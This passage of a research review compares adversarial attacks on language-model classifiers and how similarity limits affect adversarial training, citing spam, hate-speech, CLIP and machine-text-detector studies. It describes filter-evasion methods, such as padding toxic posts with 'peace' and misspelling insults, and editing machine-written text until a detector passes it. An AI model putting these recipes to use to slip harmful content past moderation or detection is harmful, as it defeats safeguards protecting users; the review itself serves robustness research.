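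The settings with α = 0 give another reason for doubt. The attacker gets no reward for fooling the victim in these settings, so it should be clearly worse at it than attackers rewarded for it. The search could try only one replacement per position during the sweep, which should have made the attacker's learned choices matter even more. If these settings still showed no consistent disadvantage, the sweep was probably too coarse to detect what the attacker had learned.

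The paper also doesn't report similarity for each value of α. The term is meant to raise similarity, and if it did so without weakening the attack, the flat accuracy results would be a reason to keep it.

### Results on sentence pairs

The main test on SNLI and MNLI used α = 1 and allowed the attack to make at most three edits, all in the hypothesis. The "untrained" rows give results for the same search with BERT's original word predictions. MNLI has two test sets, one from the same kinds of source as its training data (matched) and one from different sources (mismatched).

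| Dataset | Attack | After-attack accuracy, % | Queries | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | RL-ATTACK | 2.03 | 13 | 0.65 |
| SNLI | Untrained | 5.73 | 18 | 0.60 |
| SNLI | TextFooler | 4.00 | 60 | 0.45 |
| MNLI, matched | RL-ATTACK | 0.90 | 15 | 0.70 |
| MNLI, matched | Untrained | 3.00 | 14 | 0.58 |
| MNLI, matched | TextFooler | 9.60 | 78 | 0.57 |
| MNLI, mismatched | RL-ATTACK | 0.80 | 16 | 0.73 |
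| MNLI, mismatched | Untrained | 2.10 | 32 | 0.63 |
| MNLI, mismatched | TextFooler | 8.30 | 86 | 0.58 |

Training raised similarity by 0.05 to 0.12, even though similarity was not part of the reward. The likely reason is that better replacements fool the victim model sooner, so the attack changes fewer words. The share of changed tokens fell from 6.0% to 5.1% on SNLI and from 4.5% to 3.2% on matched MNLI. On MNLI, most of the gain over TextFooler was present before training. The query counts exclude training queries, which the researchers consider a minor burden because they train offline against cheap models.

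RL-ATTACK's apparent lead over TextFooler in similarity may not be real. The TextFooler figures for SNLI and matched MNLI come from Jin and colleagues' 2019 paper and may be on TextFooler's angle-based scale. If so, 0.45 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.85, and 0.57 to about 0.91. RL-ATTACK's scores, described as plain cosines, would then be lower than TextFooler's. The two attacks may also have been tested on different copies of BERT.

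Nobody rated the edited sentences, and the attack has no rule on grammar. In one example, it replaced the full stop after "people" with the letter "g", and BERT's answer changed from entailment to neutral. A reader would take "peopleg" for a typo, so BERT's new answer is wrong. But the search could also replace "kid" with "girl", which can change the correct answer, so some of the attack's successes may be correct predictions. The researchers did no adversarial training, so the results don't show whether examples made without a similarity term are worse for it.

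### Attacks in which the weight matters

Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, rewrite whole sentences and found a clear effect of the weight on similarity. Their attack encodes the original text as a vector, adds random noise, and decodes the result into a new sentence. In each round it makes 20 sentences this way, queries the victim on all of them, and shifts the average of the noise to reduce the expected loss. It runs for 50 rounds, or at most 1,000 queries per text. The loss is

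max(0, log p_y(x′) − log p_z(x′)) + λ · (1 − BERTScore(x, x′))

where z is the wrong label in which the victim has most confidence. Once the victim prefers z, the first part is zero and only greater similarity can reduce the loss. RL-ATTACK's default reward, by contrast, keeps rising as confidence falls, even after the label has changed.

The shifts in the noise follow the same kind of formula as the policy gradient, so a constant penalty would have no expected effect here either. But a rewritten sentence can stay close to the original or depart from it completely, so the penalty probably varies much more. Moraffah and Liu set λ to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 in attacks on RoBERTa. As λ rose, the success rate fell and similarity increased, and they judged 0.5 and 1 to be best. The attack optimizes BERTScore, but they measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, so the increase does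 not just reflect a higher score on the metric being optimized.

Another of Moraffah and Liu's tables is hard to reconcile with this. It compares search methods, supposedly without the similarity penalty, but its figures for the full attack on BERT are the same as in the main results, with 81.2% success and a similarity of 0.721 on AG News. Either both sets of results used the penalty or neither did, unless the penalty made no difference. They also say that the attack takes too much computation to use efficiently in adversarial training.

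*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar penalty to individual tokens. Its attack, GBDA, needs access to a model's parameters. GBDA learns a probability for every token at every position, so it can follow the gradients of the victim's loss, a fluency penalty and a BERTScore penalty together. It then samples texts from these probabilities until one fools the victim. GBDA has no edit budget, so it relies mainly on the penalties to keep the text close to the original.

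Guo and colleagues learned the probabilities on GPT-2 with AG News articles, then tested the resulting texts on other models. They compared weights of 10, 20 and 50 on the similarity penalty. Higher weights led to milder edits, but the attack needed more queries to lower accuracy by the same amount. In *LBA*, moving weight from fluency to similarity reduced the number of changed words but made the texts less fluent.

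One of GBDA's successful attacks on MNLI changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value" in a hypothesis about the maximum concentration of pesticide in water. The victim model's prediction changed from contradiction to entailment. The edit removed the negation, so the original label is probably no longer correct.

Weighted rewards much like RL-ATTACK's go back at least to *DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, 2017), which trained a network to rewrite spam emails so that a filter would accept them. Wong gave fooling the filter a weight of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95 and gave similarity the rest. The rewritten emails lost their meaning more often at the higher weights. Later in training, the network began to produce strings of words typical of office email, because the reward for fooling the filter outweighed the loss of similarity. These observations come from reading samples. Every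 run ended in repetitive, nearly meaningless text.

*Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (Vijayaraghavan and Roy, 2019) gave weights of 1 to fooling the victim, 0.5 to similarity of meaning and 0.25 to similarity of spelling. With these weights, people's labels for 100 successful examples matched the original labels 94.6% of the time. When nearly all the weight was on fooling the victim, the texts drifted only partly from the originals, which Vijayaraghavan and Roy attribute to the attacker's earlier training on paraphrases and misspellings. Earlier training can therefore limit changes in meaning even without a similarity term. RL-ATTACK's mostly frozen BERT may limit them less, because its replacements, like those of A2T-MLM, need only fit the context.

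### A minimum similarity inside the reward

A reward can also include similarity without trading it against success. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained a paraphrasing model with

r(x′, x) = max(0, min(c, η · [p_y(x) − p_y(x′)])) if x′ passes every check, and 0 if it fails any

where η is a scaling factor and c is the highest possible reward. One check requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between sentence vectors. Another uses a language-inference model to reject paraphrases that contradict the original, and a third rejects sentences that are unlikely to be acceptable English. A text with a similarity of 0.79 earns nothing, while one with 0.81 can earn as much as one with 0.99. The model therefore has a strong reason to reach the minimum and no reason to go further. Roth and colleagues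 also subtract a baseline for each text and penalise the model for moving too far from its original paraphrasing behaviour.

The model still exploited the reward by writing very short sentences or by adding "nonetheless" to soften a sentence. Roth and colleagues therefore added two more checks, one on length and one on contrast phrases.

The best trained models fooled the victim on 85.5% of MR sentences and 88.1% of sentences from Financial PhraseBank, a financial news dataset. Before training, the rates were 14.5% and 11.3% with the same text generation method. Results varied widely between runs, and the paper's prose reports lower figures, 61.9% and 82.0%, which may be averages. Under the same checks, TextFooler succeeded on 67.7% and 50.9%.

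The trained model makes 48 paraphrases of each text and queries the victim on all of them. On average, 19.6 succeeded on MR and 27.6 on the financial news, so each successful example took about two queries, not counting those used in training. The model would therefore need very few queries to supply examples for adversarial training, although many of them are variants of the same sentence.

In a small human check on the financial news, only 59% of the trained model's examples kept the original label, compared with 50% for the most successful rival attack and 100% for the untrained model's paraphrases. One successful edit changed "decreased to" into "were limited to" in a sentence about net sales, and the victim model's answer moved from negative to neutral. If 59% is typical, about two in five of these examples would enter a training set with the wrong label, even though they passed both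 the similarity and contradiction checks.

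## Training on cheap examples that ignore realism

A spammer has to keep the message readable but doesn't need to hide the edits that get it past a filter, so a similarity limit is a poor model of many real attacks. Whether training examples need such a limit is a separate question. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* compares training on unrealistic examples with training on realistic ones, which take longer to make. Against realistic attacks, training on the unrealistic examples gave full protection in botnet detection, partial protection in text classification and almost none in malware detection. In the text experiment, however, the unrealistic examples used misspellings and the realistic ones used synonyms, so the result is better evidence about which kind of edit to train on than about similarity limits.

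### What an attacker has to preserve

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by what they can submit to a model. The most restricted attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways nobody would notice. A second may change it visibly as long as its content survives. A third may submit anything that looks genuine, a fourth anything that carries a particular payload, and a fifth anything at all.

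Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but viewers will put up with cropping or a wide border. A spammer has even more freedom, because any email that delivers the advertisement will do, and one written from scratch has no original to resemble.

Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real product or service where an attacker's edited input would have to be indistinguishable from the original. A subtle change can help an attacker go undetected for longer, but an attacker who can't find one can make a more obvious change or start from a different input. An attacker can even submit unedited inputs until the model gets one wrong, and a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs makes such errors easier to find.

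Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence against small changes can fail against larger ones. The best-defended classifier of handwritten digits at the time had been trained on images in which no pixel changed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background and left the digits readable.

### Getting a message past a filter

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar argument about text. People who post hate speech want to get past the filter and have others read the insult. They learn only whether the post went through, not how confident the filter was. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the filter, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries above making small edits or writing fluently. They still consider fluency useful, since spam and fake news work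 better when they read naturally.

They assembled Advbench to test attacks on tasks where real attackers exist. Its ten datasets cover unreliable news, fake reviews, toxic comments, spam and sensitive information. Their own attack, ROCKET, imitates tricks that people use on social media and uses no similarity score. It first adds harmless words to the text, such as "Reuters" for news or "peace" for toxic comments. It then misspells random words from the original, for example by turning "foolish" into "foo lish" or "foo1ish", until the filter gives the wrong label or the attack reaches its limit.

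The table gives success rates against BERT in percent, with the average number of queries in brackets, for one dataset per task. The DeepWordBug results use the stronger of its two settings.

| Task | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | ROCKET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreliable news | 0.4 (1,294) | 7.0 (3,967) | 0.2 (287) | 7.2 (300) |
| Fake reviews | 9.0 (740) | 43.0 (1,625) | 12.4 (162) | 38.7 (219) |
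| Toxic comments | 10.4 (78) | 56.8 (139) | 85.4 (22) | 72.4 (19) |
| Spam | 0.2 (962) | 2.2 (4,336) | 0.0 (264) | 1.1 (60) |
| Sensitive information | 23.9 (95) | 90.3 (141) | 79.9 (27) | 84.5 (21) |

BERT-Attack had the highest success rate on five of the ten datasets and ROCKET on four, but BERT-Attack used about 6 to 72 times as many queries as ROCKET. No attack succeeded on more than 6.5% of texts in either spam dataset, so dropping the similarity limit doesn't guarantee success. The comparison also favours ROCKET, because TextFooler and BERT-Attack normally rely on the victim model's confidence and Chen and colleagues gave every attack only the label. They didn't test an attack designed for labels alone, although their survey of earlier work lists one from 2021.

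The human ratings are better evidence for ROCKET. Three people rated how well the harmful meaning survived in 100 examples per attack and task, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). On toxic comments, ROCKET averaged 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. On fake reviews, the averages were 1.78, 1.71 and 0.45. TextFooler's similarity check does little to preserve the harmful meaning of toxic comments, probably because the attack replaces the words that matter most to the prediction, which are often the insults themselves.

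Automatic scores can be badly wrong about ROCKET's texts. For toxic comments, it adds 180 copies of "peace". Each takes six characters, counting the space, so together they make up 1,080 of the 1,083 character edits in an average tweet. A sentence encoder would probably give the edited tweet a low similarity score, even though the insult is still there. Yet perplexity fell by 98%, so the edited tweets counted as far more fluent. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is because language models have trained on a lot of informal text, but a word repeated 180 times is also very easy to predict.

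Later work on these tasks still uses such scores. *Q-FAKER* (2025) tests attacks on Advbench but measures the quality of its examples by encoder similarity, perplexity and grammatical errors.

### When an error is not an error

Without a limit on edits, researchers need another way to tell whether the model was wrong. If an attack removes the insult from a post, the filter is right to let the post through. Gilmer and colleagues explain that limiting the size of a change helps in image research, because an image close enough to a labelled one can keep its label without anyone checking it.

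Chen and colleagues use a different rule for each task. For example, an edited toxic comment must still be abusive, and an edited spam email must still be illegal or a waste of the reader's time. These rules are closer to what an attacker needs than overall similarity is, but people have to check whether each example meets them. The human ratings cover only two of the five tasks, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the success rates are too high because they include invalid examples.

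They would keep the limit on edits for adversarial training, where they think examples should be high quality. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues take almost the opposite position, accepting invalid words and grammatical errors only if the purpose is to make a model more robust. Neither paper tests its claim about training.

### Training on misspellings to resist synonyms

The text experiment in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* bears on this disagreement. The researchers trained DistilBERT on film-review sentences (the MR dataset), tweets labelled as offensive or not, and AG News. Each hardened model trained for one epoch on clean text and four on adversarial examples alone. The researchers generated these examples with either DeepWordBug, which might change "poorly" to "pKorly", or TextFooler. They then attacked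 the models with TextFooler and with PWWS, which none of the models had trained on. Making an example took 0.15 seconds with DeepWordBug, 0.57 with PWWS and 0.70 with TextFooler.

The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Training | Ordinary text | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | Ordinary | 83.7 | 5.5 | 12.2 |
| Film reviews | DeepWordBug | 83.4 | 9.3 | 19.6 |
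| Film reviews | TextFooler | 80.5 | 17.7 | 27.5 |
| Tweets | Ordinary | 81.0 | 11.6 | 18.5 |
| Tweets | DeepWordBug | 77.1 | 19.2 | 28.0 |
| Tweets | TextFooler | 78.5 | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| AG News | Ordinary | 89.6 | 16.1 | 32.4 |
| AG News | DeepWordBug | 89.8 | 17.3 | 39.9 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 89.9 | 26.1 | 45.7 |

Training on misspellings raised accuracy in all six comparisons, but the gains were only 12% to 56% as large as those from training on TextFooler's examples. The smallest gain, 1.2 points under TextFooler on AG News, could easily be due to chance in a test on 1,000 articles. The paper gives 16.94 points, the gap under PWWS, as the largest gap between the two kinds of training, but the gap on tweets under TextFooler is 24 points.

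The paper also calls the effect on ordinary accuracy negligible, which is true only for AG News. On tweets, accuracy fell by 3.9 points with misspellings and 2.6 with TextFooler's examples. On film reviews, it fell by 0.3 and 3.2 points. The paper doesn't report how much these figures vary across training runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

To see whether more of the cheap examples would close the gap, the researchers continued training with DeepWordBug for 20 epochs. Robustness went up and down but never reached the level that TextFooler's examples had given after five. Since only the first epoch used clean text, the longer run attacked each training text 19 times instead of 4. At the average times, the attacks would have taken:

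DeepWordBug: 19 × 0.15 = 2.85 seconds per text

TextFooler: 4 × 0.70 = 2.80 seconds per text

TextFooler's examples therefore protected better for about the same attack time. However, the longer DeepWordBug run kept misspelling the same texts, so it doesn't show whether misspelling a larger collection would have helped. Using the faster attack wouldn't save much time in this setting anyway. Four rounds of attacks on the 7,500 AG News training articles would take about 75 minutes with DeepWordBug and just under six hours with TextFooler.

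### Botnets and malware

Unrealistic examples did much better at protecting a detector of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The detector uses traffic statistics that must be consistent, so the total number of bytes, for example, must equal the number of connections times the average bytes per connection. The realistic attack, FENCE, produces examples that satisfy these rules. The faster attack, PGD, shifts the statistics along the gradient of the loss, and none of its examples satisfied them. Even so, training on PGD's examples raised accuracy under FENCE from 0%, 71% and 85% for the three botnets tested to 100% for all of them. Training on FENCE's examples did no better, took about eight times as long per example and harmed ordinary detection more. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) reports a similar benefit for a detector of domain names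 generated by malware. Training on vectors that no attacker could submit protected the detector against all but one of the types of attack that convert such vectors into actual names.

In malware detection, training on unrealistic examples that were quick to generate did not help the detector catch realistic attacks. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits Windows program files and runs them to check that they still work, which takes about 45 seconds per example. The detector initially caught 76.3% of the malware that AIMED had edited. Retraining on 1,500 AIMED examples raised this to 95.2%, but retraining on 1,500 unrealistic examples left it between 75.4% and 76.8%, and using 6,000 didn't help. One unrealistic attack, MoEvA2, satisfied every rule the researchers had written for the file statistics, yet its examples were no more useful than those from PGD, which broke the rules.

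Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, argue that malware detectors should train only on changes that an attacker could make to a working program. Several rounds of such training cut their attack's success rate from about 100% to about 0%. To be realistic, their edited programs have to keep working, but they need not closely resemble the originals.

### When cheap examples help

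The researchers who compared the three areas conclude that unrealistic examples help if they move an input in about the same direction as realistic ones, and about as far. For text, they measured this on the vectors from the model's last hidden layer. If h(x) is the vector for the original, x′ is a cheap edit and x″ is a realistic edit of the same text, then

similarity of direction = cos(h(x′) − h(x), h(x″) − h(x))

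They call their measure of distance "aggressiveness":

aggressiveness = D(x, x′) / D(x, xₙ)

D is the straight-line distance between the vectors for two inputs. xₙ is the nearest original input that has the attacker's target label and that the model classifies correctly. Suppose the nearest correctly classified negative review is 10 units from a positive one. An edit that moves the positive review by 8.4 units has an aggressiveness of 0.84, which is TextFooler's average on film reviews. Dividing by D(x, xₙ) makes the figures easier to compare across areas whose distances have different scales.

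| Test | Similarity of direction | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic | Protection from cheap examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | partial |
| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | partial |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | full |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | full |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | full |
| Malware, with PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | almost none |

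These two measures separate malware from the other areas but don't explain why training on unrealistic examples worked better for botnets than for text. The paper calls the botnet attacks similarly aggressive, although FENCE moved inputs about four times as far as PGD on two of the three botnets. The distances matched much more closely for text, where protection was only partial. The malware average of 42 is also hard to interpret. The same table gives a standard deviation of 629, which can only belong to AIMED and suggests that a few extreme files dominate the average.

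In text classification with two labels, it may be almost unavoidable that successful attacks push the vector in much the same direction, even when their edits look very different, because any edit that changes the label has to move the vector across the same boundary.

For text, the researchers also cite the variety of the examples. TextFooler's were more spread out than DeepWordBug's: their total distance from their centre was 6% to 104% higher, depending on the dataset and label. That total also rises with the number of successful examples, which may have differed between the attacks. For botnets, the researchers found that PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same statistic, the number of bytes sent from port 443. If most of the detector's weakness lies in one statistic, any attack that finds it can supply useful training examples, but a text classifier may have weaknesses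 in thousands of words.

A defender also needs some realistic examples to measure direction and distance. The researchers suggest collecting them from earlier attacks, then designing an attack that imitates them and takes little compute.

### Whether TextFooler's examples are realistic

The researchers call a text attack realistic if its edits preserve meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, keep enough character overlap with the original and don't look suspicious. They take these requirements from Morris and colleagues and cite the same paper as evidence that synonym attacks meet them. But that paper reports that edits from TextFooler and another synonym attack often changed the meaning, and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. The researchers' own TextFooler example changes "poorly executed comedy" to "faintly executed comedy", which is not a good paraphrase.

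They also ran both attacks' successful examples through LanguageTool, which caught 87.4% of DeepWordBug's and 7.3% of TextFooler's. This shows that misspellings are easy to detect, which matters if a system checks spelling before classifying a text. TextFooler's low detection rate doesn't show that its synonyms mean the same as the originals, or that real attackers use them.

DeepWordBug may be more realistic than TextFooler if realism is judged by whether the original meaning survives. On fake reviews, Chen and colleagues' raters gave DeepWordBug a perfect 2.00 and TextFooler 1.71. On toxic comments, DeepWordBug scored between 1.03 and 1.45, depending on the setting, and TextFooler scored 0.87. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, consider paraphrasing attacks less realistic on social media than character-level attacks, the opposite of how the training experiment labels them.

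DeepWordBug doesn't misspell words the way people do, though. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) used it to misspell five common offensive words, then checked which misspellings at least 50 Reddit commenters had used. None of its 31 misspellings met that threshold, compared with 82% of those from their own attack, which collects altered spellings from real posts. People write spellings like "dirrrty" and "de-pres-sion", which follow no fixed rules. In network security, too, the attacks that researchers study may differ from those that people carry out. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection.

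If DeepWordBug's edits usually preserve the label, wrong labels can't explain why they were less useful in training. A likelier explanation is that both test attacks replaced whole words, as TextFooler did in the training examples. DistilBERT breaks an unfamiliar string such as "pKorly" into pieces, so training on misspellings probably helps it more with fragments than with rare synonyms.

The researchers didn't attack their text models with misspellings, so we don't know which kind of training would have protected better against them.

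## Restricted adversaries in three training systems of 2025

Three training methods published in 2025 limit what the attacker can do. In a spam filter, the limit restricts the attacker to emails that someone might send. In a text encoder, it keeps the training target correct, and in a detector of machine-written text, it keeps the edits inconspicuous. The researchers compared training with and without the limit for the filter and the encoder, and results were better with the limit in both cases. But much of the benefit may come simply from training against a weaker attacker.

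### A spam filter trained as a two-level game

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, model spam filtering as a game between a learner and a sender. The learner moves first and chooses the filter's weights w. The sender then sees the filter and alters m spam emails to get past it. The learner wants the weights that do best after the sender has responded:

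minimise over w the value of max { F(w, X′) : X′ in S(w) }

S(w) = the sets X′ that minimise f(w, X′) subject to cos(x′ᵢ, xᵢ) ≥ δ for every i

X′ is the set of altered emails x′₁, …, x′ₘ, and x₁, …, xₘ are the originals. F is the filter's loss on the ordinary training emails plus the altered ones. f is its loss on the altered emails with their labels reversed, so f is low when the filter mistakes spam for legitimate email. If several responses are equally good for the sender, the learner prepares for the one that does the most harm.

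With the losses used here, the sender does best by maximizing the learner's loss, although senders in such games can have other aims, such as a fraudster's profit. If the filter gives an altered spam email a probability p of being spam, the sender's loss is −log(1 − p) and the learner's is −log p, so lowering p reduces the sender's loss and raises the learner's. The game therefore reduces to ordinary adversarial training, and the main difference from the group's earlier work is the limit on the edits.

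In that earlier work, *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) let the sender generate emails freely, with no original to resemble. They dropped the distance penalty used in a game that Brückner and Scheffer proposed in 2011, and argued that this made the model more realistic. The 2025 version restores a limit because a completely free sender can produce data identical to legitimate email, which would leave a spammer with no message to deliver.

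### What the cosine minimum rules out

Benfield and colleagues illustrate the problem with a filter trained on BERT vectors of two short emails. The spam email reads "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it". Rewriting it as "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it" gives a cosine similarity of 0.992 and a sender's loss of 0.869. A string of random letters has a similarity of 0.735 but a lower loss of 0.443, so an unrestricted sender would prefer it. A minimum similarity of 0.9 would reject the random letters and allow the sensible rewrite.

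These losses correspond to spam probabilities of 58% and 36% under the paper's formula. The filter would still catch the sensible rewrite at the usual cutoff of 50%, although the paper says it evades detection.

Even gibberish scores 0.735 in the example, so the useful part of the scale is narrow. The experiments used minimum scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, which allow angles of about 26, 8 and 2.6 degrees. The sensible rewrite would fail the strictest minimum, which the researchers used for their main comparison with the unrestricted game. However, scores from the example and the experiments are only loosely comparable, because the example's vectors have 128 numbers and the experiments' vectors have 512. The sender also alters the vectors directly, so the resulting vector may not match any actual email.

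The paper argues that the cosine rule makes the sender's problem non-convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and many standard methods for solving two-level games rely on convexity. Suppose the original vector is (1, 1). The vectors (−3, 1) and (1, −3) both have a cosine of about −0.45 with it, but the point halfway between them, (−1, −1), has a cosine of −1. A minimum cosine of −0.45 therefore allows both vectors but excludes their midpoint.

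With a positive minimum this doesn't happen, because the allowed vectors form a cone around the original, which is a convex set. For example, the vectors (3, −1) and (−1, 3) both have a cosine of 0.45 with the original, and their midpoint, (1, 1), has a cosine of 1. The paper states its result for every δ between −1 and 1, but its proof and illustration use negative values. In the experiments, where δ was at least 0.9, the sender's problem was convex, but the game as a whole was not, because the filter multiplies the weights by the altered vectors and both can change.

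A cone's drawback is that it limits a vector's direction but not its length. If a vector in some permitted direction fools the filter, the filter will misclassify a longer vector in that direction with more confidence. Since there is always a longer vector, the sender has no best response for the algorithm to find, and the result may depend on where the algorithm starts and when it stops. Brückner and Scheffer's penalty avoids this because it increases with straight-line distance.

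### Restricted and unrestricted senders compared

The researchers tested their filters on emails from 1993 to 2006 and on genuine and fake Amazon reviews of phones and accessories. They trained each filter on the earliest 2,000 texts and then had it classify those from later years. This measures how well the filter handles real changes over time, which is a better check of realism than an artificial attack, though emails also change for reasons unrelated to filters. The P4 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the filter identifies both classes well.

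Both the restricted and the unrestricted game produced filters that beat ordinarily trained ones in every test year. The restricted game did slightly better overall, but its results use the best of twelve combinations of m and δ for each year, which nobody could have known in advance.

The difference was clearer when the researchers tried 100 random starting points, with two altered emails and a minimum similarity of 0.999. Scores varied much less with the restricted sender, so a team would need fewer attempts to find a good filter. Loosening the minimum to 0.9 gave the lowest median score of the three settings. Benfield and colleagues conclude that a sender with too much freedom stops behaving like real spammers.

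There is also a less interesting explanation. A sender who can barely move an email can barely change the filter. At a minimum of 0.999, the median scores were a distance of 0.0137 from those of the ordinary filter, compared with 0.0203 at 0.9. If this is the straight-line distance across the eight test years for email, the typical difference in any one year is

0.0137 / √8 ≈ 0.005

or half a point on a scale of 100. Filters that differ so little from an ordinary one will naturally have similar scores. The number of altered emails had a comparable effect. Raising it from one to ten increased the distance from 0.0068 to 0.0214, which helped in 2001 and 2006 but hurt in 2002 and 2003.

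The limit is meant to keep the threat realistic, and the results modestly support that idea. They come from a very simple model, a logistic regression on fixed BERT vectors. The algorithm also needs second derivatives, which take too much computation for large networks. In *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) have since found a way to solve such games with only first derivatives, and they also tested their method on spam.

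### Typos that may not form new words

CLIP is a pair of encoders that turn images and captions into vectors, so that a picture of a bear is close to the text "a bear". Search engines and image generators use its text encoder, and a single typo can move a caption's vector a long way. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, train the encoder to ignore typos:

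minimise over θ the average over x of max { ‖f₀(x) − f_θ(x′)‖² : x′ is an allowed edit of x }

f₀ is the original encoder and f_θ is the new one. No person labels anything. The vector that the original encoder gave to the clean caption takes the place of the label, and the new encoder has to reproduce it from the misspelled version. If an edit changes what the caption describes, this target is wrong, just as an inherited label would be.

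For this reason the researchers chose character edits over word swaps. They cite Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey and another study in which 56.5% of word-level attacks changed the meaning, and they argue that similarity checks have not solved the problem. But changing one character can also turn one word into another. When they attacked an image generator without further rules, "bear" became "beer" and "stop" became "shop", and the generator correctly drew what the new caption described.

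They therefore banned edits that create a new English word, a rule they took from earlier work on image generators. For example, "stop" may become "scop" but not "shop". The check uses a dictionary instead of a similarity score. Some new words, such as "grads" for "grass", are still allowed because the dictionary doesn't contain them.

The test printed in the paper differs slightly from the rule. It accepts an edit only if the new caption contains fewer English words than the old one. This blocks "beer", because the number of words stays the same. However, it would allow "a boat at sea on a calm day" to become "a boat at season a calm day", where replacing a space with an "s" turns two words into one. Such cases are probably rare.

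The attack used in training, LEAF, finds each edit in two steps. It tries a space at ρ random positions in the caption and keeps the position where the loss is highest. It then tries ρ random characters there and keeps the one that gives the highest loss. Because the number of tries doesn't depend on the caption's length, a GPU can attack many captions at once. Attacking 128 captions took 3.2 seconds with ρ = 50, compared with 15 seconds for the faster version of Charmer, an existing attack. One epoch of training with either attack gave about the same robustness.

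### Training CLIP with and without the rule

The researchers trained the encoder with and without the rule, using one or two edits per caption and several values of ρ. They started from a version of CLIP whose image encoder was already robust. The model classifies ImageNet photographs by comparing each one with captions such as "a photo of a cat", and AG News articles by comparing each one with one picture per topic. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the 24 runs.

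| Edits | Tries per step (ρ) | Rule | Photographs | Attacked photographs | Attacked articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | no | 74.5 | 46.5 | 60.7 |
| 1 | 20 | yes | 73.6 | 46.3 | 60.7 |
| 1 | 50 | no | 65.5 | 42.0 | 66.3 |
| 1 | 50 | yes | 72.6 | 46.0 | 63.2 |
| 2 | 2 | no | 73.3 | 46.5 | 63.3 |
| 2 | 50 | no | 53.3 | 30.5 | 67.8 |
| 2 | 50 | yes | 70.5 | 45.3 | 63.5 |

Before this training, accuracy was 74.7% on photographs and 44.5% on attacked articles. With one edit and ρ = 50, training lowered accuracy on photographs by 9.2 points without the rule and by 2.1 points with it. With two edits, the losses were 21.4 and 4.2 points. Accuracy on attacked articles was 3 to 4 points higher without the rule than with it. The researchers chose one edit, ρ = 50 and the rule for their final models.

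The damage to photograph classification fits the idea that edits that form new words give the encoder wrong training targets. If the encoder learns to give "cat" and "car" the same vector, the model can no longer tell pictures of cats from pictures of cars. In the runs without the rule, the vectors for ten ImageNet labels moved closer together as the attack got stronger. By contrast, accuracy on unaltered articles stayed between 77% and 79% in every run, probably because the articles are labelled only by topic.

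Comparing runs with equal robustness, however, suggests that a weaker attack can protect clean accuracy about as well as the rule does. With two edits and two tries per step, training without the rule did at least as well as the chosen setting on all three measures in the table. It scored 8 altered captions per original, compared with 100 for the chosen setting. With one edit, training with two tries and no rule matched the robustness of training with 20 tries and the rule, and kept slightly more accuracy on photographs. These are single runs, and differences of less than a point mean little.

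The attack on articles did not obey the rule, which favors encoders trained on edits that form new words. Retrieval and image generation would be a fairer test because the researchers applied the rule to those attacks, but they report those results only for encoders trained with the rule. When an attack changed two characters in a search query, the final version of the CLIP model in the table ranked the right image first 40.2% of the time, compared with 30.7% for the original. On unaltered queries, the rates were 48.7% and 49.1%, respectively.

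The rule is meant to keep the label, or here the target vector, valid. Its clearest measured benefit is clean accuracy under a strong attack. Nobody has tested whether an encoder trained without the rule would confuse "bear" with "beer" when used to generate images, the kind of error the rule was meant to prevent.

### Restoring words that the attack did not need

In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a detector of machine-written text together with an attacker that edits such texts until they pass as human writing. The attacker replaces important tokens one at a time. After a success, it puts the original tokens back one by one, querying the detector each time, and keeps each restoration only if the text still passes, so this step cannot lower the success rate. Against an ordinary detector, the success rate stayed at 96.6%, while the share of changed tokens fell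 from 11.3% to 7.3% and the number of queries per text rose from 31 to 63.

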